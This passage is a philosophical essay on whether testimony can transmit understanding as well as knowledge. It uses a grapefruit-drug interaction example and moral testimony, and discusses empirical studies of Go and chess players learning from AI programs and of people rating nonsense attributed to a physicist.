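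Both premises are too general. Hazlett imagines coming home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. You understand at once, without effort, why the pillow is ruined. Learning from testimony, however, can take a lot of effort. A listener who hears that "we cannot observe a superposition because of the phenomenon of decoherence" has to learn some quantum physics before he can know what the speaker knows. Malfatti (2020), who gives that example in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, suggests that the argument seems compelling only because its defenders compare easy knowledge with hard understanding. To save the argument, they would have to identify some kind of work that understanding always takes and learning from testimony never does. Hazlett doubts that they can do this without demanding too much of people who understand or too little of people who learn from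 testimony.

Another argument is that understanding requires the feeling people have when something puzzling finally makes sense. No speaker can transmit a feeling by testimony, so it seems that no speaker can transmit understanding. Hazlett doesn't attribute the whole argument to anyone, though he refers to Hills and Sarah McGrath on the premise about transmitting feelings. He points out that the argument is invalid. To know that a shop is shut on Sundays, a listener must be able to draw obvious conclusions from that fact, such as that the shop won't be open this Sunday. Nobody can give her that ability by testimony, but a speaker can still give her the knowledge by telling her that the shop is shut on Sundays.

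The feeling also seems to be a result of understanding rather than a part of it. When a driver whose old car is straining and lurching suddenly realises that the parking brake is on, he has the feeling because he now understands the problem. The owner of the chewed pillow understands without having the feeling. People can also have it when they are wrong, as a customer might who decides that the acid in grapefruit juice must dissolve the tablets too fast.

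Zagzebski and Hills have a stronger argument, which is about ability. Zagzebski compares understanding to mastering an art or skill. Hills says that someone who understands why *p* has the connection between *p* and its reasons under her control. She can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words, she can reason from the cause to the effect and back again, and she can do the same in similar cases. The argument is then:

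1. Understanding is a kind of intellectual ability.
2. Nobody can transmit an ability by testimony.
3. Therefore, nobody can transmit understanding by testimony.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates the second premise with penalty kicks. You can listen carefully to advice on scoring and trust it blindly, but you won't learn to score until you kick the ball yourself.

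Hazlett thinks understanding explains these abilities, and so denies that it consists of them. On his view, someone can predict what a policy would do because she understands why the climate is changing. He grants that people sometimes come to understand something by trying to explain it, but he compares them to a guest feeling along the wall of a dark hotel room for the light switch. The guest learns where the switch is by finding it, and can find it afterwards because he knows where it is. This reply is hard to assess, since it isn't clear what would be left of someone's understanding if she lost all the abilities on Hills's list.

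Hazlett also questions whether abilities always take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin explains how to test whether meat is done. If you touch your index finger lightly to your thumb and press the muscle below the thumb, you feel how firm rare meat is. Adding the middle finger shows you medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. Someone who hears this can do it the first time. This is a good counterexample, but the cook already knew how to press two things and compare them, and Pépin told her how to use that ability. The player on the bench has no such ability to build on.

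The oldest argument that testimony cannot transmit understanding goes back to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a jury that relies on hearsay to reach a correct verdict about something only an eyewitness could know. He says the jurors judge truly but without *epistēmē*, which many translators render as "understanding". Zagzebski, too, describes understanding as a state of direct awareness of what one understands. If understanding is a kind of acquaintance, then testimony cannot transmit it, because nobody becomes acquainted with something, such as the streets of Kinshasa, by hearing about it.

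Hazlett answers that people understand many things they are not acquainted with. Parents can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without having seen or heard the children take them, and it is unclear what it would even mean to be acquainted with natural selection. Nor does understanding have to be *based* on acquaintance, since the parents can infer what happened. Some basketball tactics may be impossible to understand without watching them, but some plain facts are also impossible to reasonably believe without seeing the evidence. Plato's jury doesn't really help modern pessimists, who need a case where testimony gives people knowledge without understanding. Socrates contrasts *epistēmē* with true judgement, so if he is right, the jurors seem to lack both.

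Zagzebski also argues that understanding is not propositional. Someone who understands a thing sees how its parts relate to each other and to the whole, and may represent this with maps, graphs or three-dimensional models. If testimony conveys only propositions, it cannot convey understanding. Hazlett replies that people can know a proposition without having a sentence for it. For example, he knows exactly where Traverse City is without having a sentence for its location. A map may therefore represent a proposition too.

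Boyd argues that much of what a person understands can be put into propositions. In baseball, a pitcher may deliberately throw four balls the batter can't hit, which lets the batter go to first base. To understand why, a spectator needs to know that this batter is very good, that the next one is poor, and that the pitcher's team needs only one more out. A knowledgeable friend can tell her all this. She also has to grasp how these facts together make the pitcher's choice sensible, and Boyd agrees with the pessimists that her friend can't do this for her.

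### Easy understanding

Boyd defends optimism by arguing that listeners sometimes grasp the connections just by taking in what the speaker says. If someone with a basic idea of videogames hears that in *Pong* you move the paddle to hit the square, she understands how to play as soon as she understands the sentence. Boyd calls this "easy understanding" because it requires no special background or skill.

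Whether something is easy also depends on the listener. Suppose a coach says that beating a left-handed boxer is just like beating a right-handed one, except that you have to counter the left instead of the right. An experienced boxer may understand how to do it just from hearing this, whereas a beginner might have to think it over or spar with a left-hander first. Boyd says the experienced boxer can "slot in" the new information among connections she already grasps.

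Pessimists may object that the boxer still does the grasping herself. Boyd replies that listeners always do some of the work themselves, since even to learn a fact they must interpret the speaker and form the belief. Yet we don't conclude from this that testimony only lays the groundwork for knowledge. If fitting in a new piece of information takes no more work than that, there is no reason to say that testimony provides understanding only indirectly.

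This convincingly answers anyone who thinks the obstacle is effort. But the boxer already had her own understanding of boxing, and the coach told her one thing she could use rather than giving her his understanding.

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, brings out the difference by comparing two principles. One says that if a speaker knows something and a listener believes it on her word, with no defeater, then the listener knows it too. Lackey needed an unusual counterexample to this. Bill's neighbour Jill truthfully tells him that she has seen an orca. He believes her, but he doesn't seem to know it, because he is so obsessed with her that no evidence could have made him distrust her.

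The corresponding principle for understanding is that if a speaker understands a subject and a listener believes what the speaker says about it, with no defeater, then the listener understands it too. Counterexamples are common. As an undergraduate, Gordon heard lectures on anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's difficult theory of how mind and body are related. The professor understood the theory and explained it accurately, and Gordon trusted the professor and believed what she heard. But she understood the theory only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

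The comparison is fair even though one principle is about a single fact and the other is about a whole subject. If a student comprehends and believes fifty true statements in a lecture, she would normally know fifty things, but she might still not see how they fit together. So Gordon is right that believing someone who understands isn't generally enough for understanding, though Boyd is also right that it is sometimes enough, when the listener already has the rest of what she needs.

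### Reasons of one's own

Tanigawa accepts that understanding can be easy and knowledge hard, but he defends pessimism on other grounds. He borrows Jonathan Kvanvig's idea of subjective justification, which a person has when she bases a belief on her own standards for what is true. Objective justification, by contrast, links a belief reliably to the truth. Tanigawa says that if a man's reliable intuition makes him believe it will rain tomorrow, he knows that it will but doesn't understand it, because his belief isn't subjectively justified.

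The father in the house-fire case has both kinds of justification. He passes on the objective kind, which is enough for knowledge, when he tells his son about the wiring. He can't pass on the subjective kind, because the boy lacks his father's background knowledge and abilities. Tanigawa concludes that testimony can't transmit understanding the way it transmits knowledge.

The boy may seem to have a good reason by his own standards, since his father said so and is usually right. Tanigawa replies that the father hasn't transmitted this reason, because it isn't why he himself believes in the wiring. The father could state his own reasons, but whether they justify the belief to the boy would depend on what the boy already knows. According to Tanigawa, objective justification passes to the listener whenever the exchange succeeds, with no further condition.

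This last claim is weaker than it looks, because what the listener already knows also affects whether an exchange succeeds. A customer who has no idea what "CYP3A4" means doesn't come to know anything about the enzyme, however good the pharmacist's evidence is. If an exchange succeeds only when the listener comprehends the statement, Tanigawa needs to say why it can't also depend on the listener following the explanation. Many philosophers would also deny that the man with the intuition knows that it will rain. Even so, Tanigawa has found a difference that Boyd's cases don't remove. Although the boy can know about the wiring without having any of his father's evidence, he can't understand the fire until he himself sees how wiring could cause one.

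### Teachers who do not understand

Malfatti argues in her paper on generating understanding that a speaker can give a listener understanding that the speaker herself lacks. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who has to give a seminar on climate change. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), masters the theory that human activity is warming the planet, and teaches it well. She can explain how its claims depend on one another, use it to predict what will happen to a glacier, and answer her students' questions. But she doesn't believe it, and privately thinks the warming is natural and will reverse itself.

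Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from using it to understand the world. People can understand Ptolemy's theory of the planets while knowing it is false. Lilith likewise understands the theory of climate change but not climate change itself. Philosophers who think understanding requires true beliefs will say she is wrong about the cause of the warming. Malfatti thinks those who don't require true beliefs can still fault Lilith, because she prefers the theory that is harder to defend on her evidence and, as a layperson, disagrees with nearly all the experts.

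The teacher never says "according to the theory", so her students assume that she believes what she says, and they come to believe it themselves. She has also taught them how the theory works, so they end up understanding why temperatures are rising, even though she does not.

The example makes it plausible that a speaker can help others gain an understanding she lacks, but it may not worry a pessimist much. Lilith does understand the explanation. She lacks only belief in it, which everyone agrees testimony can produce. She also does more than make assertions, since she helps the students see how the claims fit together and answers their questions. Tanigawa gives a simpler example of the same kind, in which a detective comes to understand a crime by connecting facts supplied by several witnesses, none of whom understands it.

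### Telling, explaining and teaching

Pessimists usually think of testimony as one person saying that *p* and another believing it. Hazlett calls this the overly simple model, because people learn from each other in other ways. A speaker can show someone how a man danced by imitating him. A storyteller can get listeners to share a point of view. A speaker can explain something, often with comparisons and questions. Alfred Hitchcock reportedly explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that goes off, which only surprises the audience, with one that doesn't. In another of Hazlett's examples, a father refuses to say whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert, and instead says that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting and sometimes takes breaks from them.

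Hazlett thinks pessimism would be uninteresting if "testimony" were defined to exclude explanations. He proposes three marks of testimony. The listener would give up her belief if she learned that the speaker wasn't credible, she may refer anyone who asks for the evidence to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if the belief turns out to be wrong. Hazlett argues that understanding gained from an explanation can have all three.

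This seems right about only part of what the listener gains. Suppose the pharmacist tells the biology student that CYP3A4 destroys much of the drug in the gut before it reaches the blood. The student sees why blocking the enzyme would make a normal dose too strong. If the pharmacist then turns out to be an impostor, the student loses her reason to believe that the enzyme destroys the drug. But she still sees that *if* it does, blocking it will let more of the drug through. She wouldn't refer anyone to the pharmacist for that step, and she couldn't blame the pharmacist if she had got it wrong. Hazlett's marks apply to the facts in the explanation and to any connections she takes on trust, but not to the connections she sees for herself.

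Malfatti and Eric Gilbertson both discussed the role of trust in the journal *Theoria* in 2020. Some pessimists had argued that the kind of trust by which people pass on knowledge is incompatible with understanding. Malfatti rejected this argument, along with those from effort and from grasping. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, replied that one of the arguments she had considered has a stronger version that escapes her objection. He thought this version failed too, and that if people can't transmit understanding, the nature of trust is not the reason. Unlike Malfatti, he also gave a positive argument that people can transmit understanding, though he still found it puzzling how they do. The example of the student at the counter makes it plausible that trust is no obstacle, since she takes the pharmacist's word about the enzyme while working out for herself what follows.

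The word "transmit" causes as much trouble as "testimony". Tanigawa reports that Malfatti distinguishes two conceptions of transmission. On the strict conception, the listener depends entirely on the speaker, who deserves all the credit. On the liberal one, testimony need only play a robust and salient part in causing the result. People hardly ever transmit even knowledge by the strict standard, and Malfatti sees no reason to deny that they transmit understanding by the liberal one. Tanigawa accepts the liberal standard but still maintains that knowledge and understanding pass between people in different ways. This difference is substantive, though much of the dispute is about words.

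Teaching usually involves many statements, so it might pass on understanding where a single remark fails. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, treats a series of history lectures, or a biology course with no laboratory work, as extended testimony. He follows Aristotle in taking understanding to be knowledge of causes, but broadens this to systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. A house may have burned down because of an explosion, because it was made of wood, and because its owner wanted the insurance money. Someone who knows how the fire depended on all of these understands it better than someone who knows only one. Greco argues that because teachers can pass on knowledge of each such relation, they can also pass on understanding, and that schools and universities exist partly to do so.

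Greco thinks people deny that telling can pass on understanding because good teachers also train students to find things out for themselves. Chemistry students, for example, do experiments to learn how to run them. If the purpose were to know the results first-hand, students would be worse off for every experiment they missed.

Greco is right that understanding a subject is different from being able to do research in it. But Gordon wasn't trying to do research when she failed to understand her lectures. A student could also learn each dependence relation as an isolated fact, just as the boy learned about the wiring. More statements help only if the student can connect them, and the purpose of universities doesn't guarantee that lectures alone will enable her to do so.

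Gordon therefore looks at what speakers do besides making statements, mainly in counselling. A client may already have all the relevant facts but fail to connect them because of a false assumption or low self-esteem. The counsellor might ask what he would advise someone else to do in his situation, and the client may then see that his own behaviour was reasonable. Asking this question isn't testimony, even on a broad definition, because the counsellor asserts nothing. The pharmacist's customer comes to know about his tablets by deferring to the pharmacist, but a client who treats the counsellor as an authority may accept a wrong interpretation and so fail to understand himself. Counsellors therefore try to be tentative when they offer interpretations.

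Counsellors also explain theories. A client who learns how family members come to depend on one another may use the idea to understand a current relationship that the counsellor knows little about. The client himself applies the explanation to facts that only he has.

### What the listener already has

Pessimists and optimists can agree that the same remark may give one listener understanding and leave another with only a fact. Malfatti's *On Understanding and Testimony* (2019) explains this by taking understanding to depend on how new information fits with what a person already believes. Someone may fail to understand a thing because nothing she believes would have led her to expect it, because it contradicts something she believes, or because it is unconnected to her other beliefs. In the last case it is "epistemically inert", meaning she can't use it to draw conclusions or decide what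 to do.

The biology student needs to hear only one statement, that the enzyme destroys much of the drug in the gut and that the dose allows for this. She can then work out how the juice affects the dose, and that the enzyme gives her no reason to worry about drugs it doesn't break down.

The customer who thinks enzymes act only on food finds that the same statement conflicts with her belief, because a tablet isn't food. She may decide she misheard, or accept the statement without seeing how it could be true. The pharmacist has to correct this mistake before the explanation can help, but won't know about it unless the customer says something that reveals it. The pharmacist could also use a comparison. If you need one litre of water at the end of the garden and your bucket loses half on the way, you start with two. If someone plugs the hole without telling you, two litres arrive. The customer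 understands buckets, so she can see why an ordinary tablet becomes too strong even if she is still unsure about enzymes.

The boy whose house burned down has no mistaken belief to give up, but he doesn't know how wiring could cause a fire. His father's answer is still useful to him, because if he remembers it when a teacher shows his class a thin wire glowing as current passes through it, he may understand why his house burned down, even though the teacher has never heard of the fire.

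## What does a listener lack who knows the answer but not the reasons?

The boy who remembers that faulty wiring burned his house down has a true belief, but he can do little with it yet. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks whether a true opinion is any less useful than knowledge. Suppose one man knows the road to Larissa, a city in Thessaly, because he has travelled it. Another has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Socrates points out that the second man will guide people there just as well. Meno wonders why, then, anyone values knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions are useful while they stay, he says, but they soon escape unless their owner ties them down by working out why they are true.

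By modern standards, the second man may also have knowledge if a reliable friend told him which road to take. He lacks something closer to understanding why.

The customer who has only the pharmacist's word could easily lose his true belief about grapefruit. Suppose he takes simvastatin, and a neighbour tells him the warning is a myth, since she has drunk the juice with her statin for years and feels fine. He can only weigh her experience against the pharmacist's word. Someone who understood the warning would ask which statin she takes. If it is pravastatin, her experience is no evidence against the warning, because CYP3A4, the enzyme that grapefruit inhibits, does little to break that drug down.

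Trust can also make a belief stable. A man who never doubts his pharmacist will keep believing what he was told even if a neighbour disagrees. But he would believe it just as firmly if the pharmacist were wrong, whereas someone who knows the reasons has some idea of what should change her mind.

### Six abilities and a glass of juice

Hills's paper *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes in more detail what a person with the reasons can do. Let *p* be the fact that grapefruit juice makes a normal dose of simvastatin too strong, and let *q* be the reason, that the juice blocks an enzyme which would have destroyed much of the drug in the gut. Someone who understands why *p* can, at least to some extent:

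1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p* from the information that *q*;
4. conclude that *p′* from the information that *q′*, where these are similar to *p* and *q* but not the same;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when she learns that *p′*.

A customer who knows only the rule "no grapefruit with this tablet" can obey it perfectly without any of these abilities. Their absence matters when his doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin or the antifungal itraconazole. Both inhibit CYP3A4, as grapefruit does, but his rule mentions only grapefruit. A woman who understands the rule and reads in the leaflet that clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme can use the fourth ability to conclude that her simvastatin will become too strong, and will ring the pharmacist before taking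 both. If her brother, who also takes simvastatin, complains of aching muscles a week after starting the antibiotic, she can use the sixth ability to suggest a likely cause.

She can also see when the rule does not apply. The juice acts mainly on the enzyme in the gut, so she would expect it to have little effect on a drug injected into a vein. If a drug worked only after the enzyme converted it into its active form, she would expect the juice to make the dose too weak. And she would expect St John's wort, a herbal remedy that makes the body produce more of the enzyme, to weaken the effect of her simvastatin.

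She can't do all this from the mechanism alone. She will have to learn from a leaflet or a pharmacist that clarithromycin inhibits the enzyme and that pravastatin hardly depends on it, but because she understands the mechanism, she knows which facts to ask for.

A little understanding can also be worse than none. Suppose a man knows that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut, and decides he can safely drink it at breakfast and take his tablet at bedtime, because the juice will be gone by then. But the juice disables the enzyme, and the gut needs a day or more to make enough new enzyme. He is less safe than the customer who simply avoids grapefruit.

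A longer list of rules could replace understanding only in the cases that someone had foreseen and written down. If a leaflet covered clarithromycin, itraconazole, St John's wort and injections, a customer who obeyed it would do as well as the woman in those cases, and better than the man with the breakfast juice. A customer who could telephone a pharmacist at any moment would not depend on a list, but he would still have to realise that he had something to ask, and a man who thinks the problem is fruit has no reason to ring about an antibiotic.

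### Doing right on someone else's word

Nobody thinks less of the customer for avoiding grapefruit only because a pharmacist told him to. Hills thinks morality is different. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

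Hills does not deny that Eleanor could know this. According to *Testifying Understanding*, Hills argues that people who think testimony cannot pass on moral knowledge end up either as sceptics about moral knowledge or with an implausible view of testimony. Her complaint is about what Eleanor does with the knowledge. We can set out the argument like this:

1. A right action has moral worth, meaning that it reflects well on the person, only if she does it for the reasons that make it right.
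2. Eleanor has her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't grasp what makes it wrong.
3. So when Eleanor refuses a steak, she does the right thing (if her friend is correct), but her action lacks moral worth.

Eleanor also can't justify her choice except by naming her friend, and she won't know what to think about leather or eggs. The customer suffers the same losses. The loss of moral worth is different, because Eleanor would suffer it even if her friend were always there to give her a correct answer.

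Sliwa disputes the first premise. Her *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) and later work argue that people often seek moral advice and that doing so can be admirable. Suppose a man has to choose between keeping a promise to his sister and helping a sick colleague. He fears he is biased, so he asks a wise friend and does what she says. On Sliwa's view, a right action has moral worth if the person wants to do what is right and knows what that is. The man already wants to do what is right, and his friend can give him the knowledge he lacks.

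This seems right about the man, who deserves credit for caring enough to ask. But he already understands most of what is at stake, since he knows why promises matter and why sick people need help. Eleanor knows much less. If her friend had told her that eating lentils was wrong, she would have given up lentils just as conscientiously. Sliwa can reply that Eleanor would then have had a false belief, not knowledge, so Sliwa's view doesn't give her credit for giving up lentils. Even so, the example shows that Eleanor is responding to her friend and not to anything about animals. We can admire her conscientiousness and still think that a woman who refuses the steak because of how the animal lived has something more.

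Boyd replies in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (2020) that the problem is deference, not testimony itself. A listener defers when she accepts a verdict just because the speaker gave it. But a speaker and a listener can also cooperate. The speaker offers reasons, and the listener helps work out why the verdict is true. Boyd thinks a listener can gain moral understanding this way and then act on it for the right reasons.

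Hills could accept much of this. She recommends treating what other people say about moral questions as advice to weigh for oneself, which is close to what Boyd calls cooperation. They still disagree about whether understanding gained this way comes *from testimony*, as in the general dispute about telling and understanding. On either view, if her friend describes how farmers keep the animals, Eleanor needs no training to see why that matters, because she knows what pain is. She may find it harder to judge whether the animals' pain outweighs her own pleasure and her family's traditions, and if she leaves that judgement to her friend, she is deferring again.

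### Moves without reasons in Go

It is hard to measure how much someone loses by having only the answer to a moral question, because moral questions have no score. The loss is easier to measure in board games, which do. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals could study its moves but had to argue among themselves about why it had made them.

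That changed in October 2017, when programmers released Leela Zero, a strong program that anyone could run. Tools built on it showed players its candidate moves and the estimated chance of winning after each. Players could also try a different move and see how the program would exploit it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used these two dates in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* to compare learning from moves alone with learning from moves and analysis.

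They collected about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020; their match records covered 357 players. For each move, they had Leela Zero estimate the player's chance of winning after the move he made and after the move the program would have chosen. They call the difference the "Human-AI Gap". If the program's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 per cent, the gap is 3 percentage points. The gap averaged about 3.5 points over all moves.

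The gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero appeared, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. In moves 51 to 140, players did no better than before.

To check whether players would have improved by then anyway, Shin and colleagues looked at professionals who were doing compulsory military service and had little chance to use the programs. These players did not improve. After October 2017, players with access reduced their gap in the first 50 moves by 0.28 points more than those in military service did (standard error 0.09). Military service itself does not seem to explain the difference, since it had no significant effect on the gap in the years before AlphaGo.

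When only AlphaGo's moves were available, the corresponding figure was 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.13. This is indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as the later one. The comparison with soldiers is therefore good evidence that the analysis helped, but only weak evidence that the bare moves did not. The stronger evidence about the bare moves is that the gap among professionals in general stayed almost flat for a year and a half after AlphaGo's win.

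It is less clear that the players learned *reasons*. Leela Zero gives no explanations in words. It gives more answers, including some about moves that nobody played, and the player has to work out what makes one move better than another. He also gets answers about positions from his own games, which AlphaGo's published games could not give him. A better comparison would keep the answers the same and vary only the reasons. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses this kind of design. Chess learners practise with recommended moves that come with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one, and then solve test puzzles.

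Players might also have memorised the program's openings. Memory helps most at the beginning of a game, because similar positions recur there, and professionals improved only in that part of the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of such a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional decisions from 1950 to 2021, and attributes part of the improvement to players making more novel moves. Players could still have copied those moves, since a move taken from a program can be new to human play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a burst of change in openings in 2018, but it was brief and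 modest by historical standards.

The middle game, where positions seldom repeat, is a better test of Hills's fourth ability, and later evidence suggests that professionals still struggle there. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the unsettled groups of stones and disputed areas on a board depend on one another. When this interdependence is high, a single move can change the prospects of several at once. In professional games it rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its old level. But in evenly balanced positions, people make more and more errors as the middle game goes on, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals appear to have learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do. The rise in interdependence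 began years before AlphaGo, so these programs can't be its only cause.

A case of cheating shows how well someone can do with bare answers as long as they keep coming. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional secretly used a program during an online match against a leading player, and later confessed. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 points in that match, compared with 2.4 points in her 51 other matches. Like a traveller whose guide knows the road to Larissa, she needed no reasons as long as the program could choose her next move.

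The results from chess are different. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed over 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of play mostly rose steadily over four decades. The neural-network programs that arrived in the late 2010s made no significant difference to the best players. This need not conflict with the results from Go. Chess players had been able to analyse their games with very strong programs since around 2000, so the new ones changed less about how they could learn.

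### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's network turns each position it considers into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines it had considered. They looked for simple patterns, which they call concepts, that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker in the preferred line. They kept a concept only if training on examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the right move in new examples. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also discarded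 concepts that fitted human games at least as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

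| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, a square it could have reached in the first place. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle moved it straight to e3. The detour helps White because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose. A player who had memorised only the move to g5 could play it, but after the retreat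 he would seem to have gained nothing, and he would have no reason to look for the sacrifice.

Conversely, someone can find the right answer without knowing all the reasons for it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who chose AlphaZero's move in the first stage. White was a pawn behind, and the move gained space on the side where he planned to attack. He understood the general plan but missed a queen move that was part of it. In the last stage, he faced a new position requiring the same concept and rejected AlphaZero's move because he thought Black could then keep extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to space. His first answer had earned full marks, so it was not clear how much of the idea he had missed until he tried the second puzzle.

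The results also suggest that a person can have some of Hills's abilities without the others. A grandmaster who solves new puzzles of the same kind has something like the fourth ability, to draw conclusions in similar cases, but it is unclear whether he could explain the concept in his own words, which is the second. Even the researchers find their concepts hard to describe, and warn that their descriptions may miss part of a concept. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) instead looks for explanations of moves in ordinary language, by finding ideas that turn up more often in winning positions than in losing ones. If a person can have some of the abilities without the others, it may be better to ask which ones she has than whether she understands.

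Schut and colleagues rightly call their study a proof of concept. Four players solved about a hundred puzzles, some of which may have been easier than others. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, the players may have started looking for strange moves in general, although the researchers think such experienced players are less likely to do this. Because no group saw the moves without the continuations, the study cannot show that the continuations made the difference. In the last stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and the scoring gives them no credit for getting part of the way.

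In both games, a program also determined which answers were right. Relying on it seems reasonable for the Go professionals, because winners had smaller gaps on average than losers. The rules of Go and chess are also fixed, so an idea that works in one position has a good chance of working in a similar one. A patient who takes several drugs has no program to check her decisions, and if her muscles ache, the juice is only one of many possible causes.

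## How do people treat claims they do not understand?

The grandmasters who worked through AlphaZero's puzzles could compare their moves with the program's and see that they had missed something, but the customer who nods when the pharmacist mentions CYP3A4 has nothing to compare his understanding with. Philosophers mostly use imagined cases to argue about people like him, but psychologists have tested how real people treat claims they can't follow.

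### Nonsense from a physicist

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, used statements that nobody could understand because they had no meaning. The statements came from the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings fashionable spiritual words into grammatical sentences. Each of 10,195 people in 24 countries read and rated two of them, both three sentences long. One appeared against a blackboard covered in equations, beside a photograph of a man in an old-fashioned suit, introduced as an authority on particle physics. The other appeared against a purple galaxy, beside a man in robes, supposedly an authority on world religions. The researchers varied which man each text appeared with, so the wording could not explain a difference in the ratings.

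Participants rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the physicist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the guru's (95% credible interval 0.60 to 0.79), and the physicist's average rating was higher in every country. Hoogeveen and colleagues had predicted no overall difference because they expected highly religious people to favour the guru, but religious people also favoured the physicist, though by a smaller margin.

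About 76 per cent of participants rated the physicist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. The first figure is weak evidence that three in four people would believe nonsense from a physicist. The median rating was the midpoint itself, which is where someone with no opinion would put a statement, and participants had nothing at stake in their answers. The gap between the two men is better evidence, because the same people rated both on the same scale. The gap also isn't just a result of seeing the men side by side, since it was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when only the first statement each person read was counted.

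A participant who gives the physicist a 6 can't believe what his statement means, because it has no meaning. She can believe that he said something true, but she would be wrong, like the parishioners who heard about Blictris in a sermon, because she assumes that he made a claim. Her rating is still fairly sensible, because if physicists are usually right about such things, an obscure sentence from a physicist is more likely to be true than one from a stranger in robes.

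The experiment does not show whether she was judging by his profession, his suit or the equations. His profession is a plausible explanation, because in a separate survey of 117,191 people in 143 countries, people in all but three countries trusted scientists more than traditional healers on average. Hoogeveen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no name attached.

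### When obscurity looks like depth

In these experiments, people seem to accept statements despite their obscurity. Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* (2010) that obscurity can help a statement gain acceptance. He says that readers of intellectual gurus too often think that what they have failed to grasp is profound, and he explains this by the psychology of trust and interpretation.

Suppose a student can't follow a page by a famous philosopher. Either the page is badly written or the thought is too deep for him. If he trusts the author, he will prefer the second explanation, and the harder he has to work, the deeper he will assume the thought is. He tells his friends that the book is profound, which gives them another reason to trust the author when they get stuck on the same page. None of them will want to be the first to say that the page contains no deep thought. Sperber thinks this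 kind of process can escalate across a whole population, until readers admire an author far more than the work deserves.

If Sperber is right, readers should find an obscure version of a thought deeper than a clear version when they trust the author, but not when they have no reason to trust him. Hoogeveen and colleagues did not test this, because all their statements were obscure. Their participants spent a median of 28.3 seconds on the physicist's statement and 27.0 seconds on the guru's, which is a slight hint that trust makes people try harder. But the effect is very small, and participants were no better at recognising the physicist's words afterwards.

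Some earlier experiments that Hoogeveen and colleagues mention come closer. Adding irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation to a claim improved people's opinion of it, though later replications suggest that a picture of a brain alone may not have this effect. Only people with little training in the subject were impressed. A mathematician can see that the equation adds nothing to the claim, but other readers can't. The customer might likewise find the pharmacist's warning more convincing because it includes the name "CYP3A4", which he doesn't understand.

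### One God in the creed and another in the story

If Sperber's theory of reflective belief is right, people who accept a claim only because of its source will be ready to repeat it but will seldom use it as a premise.

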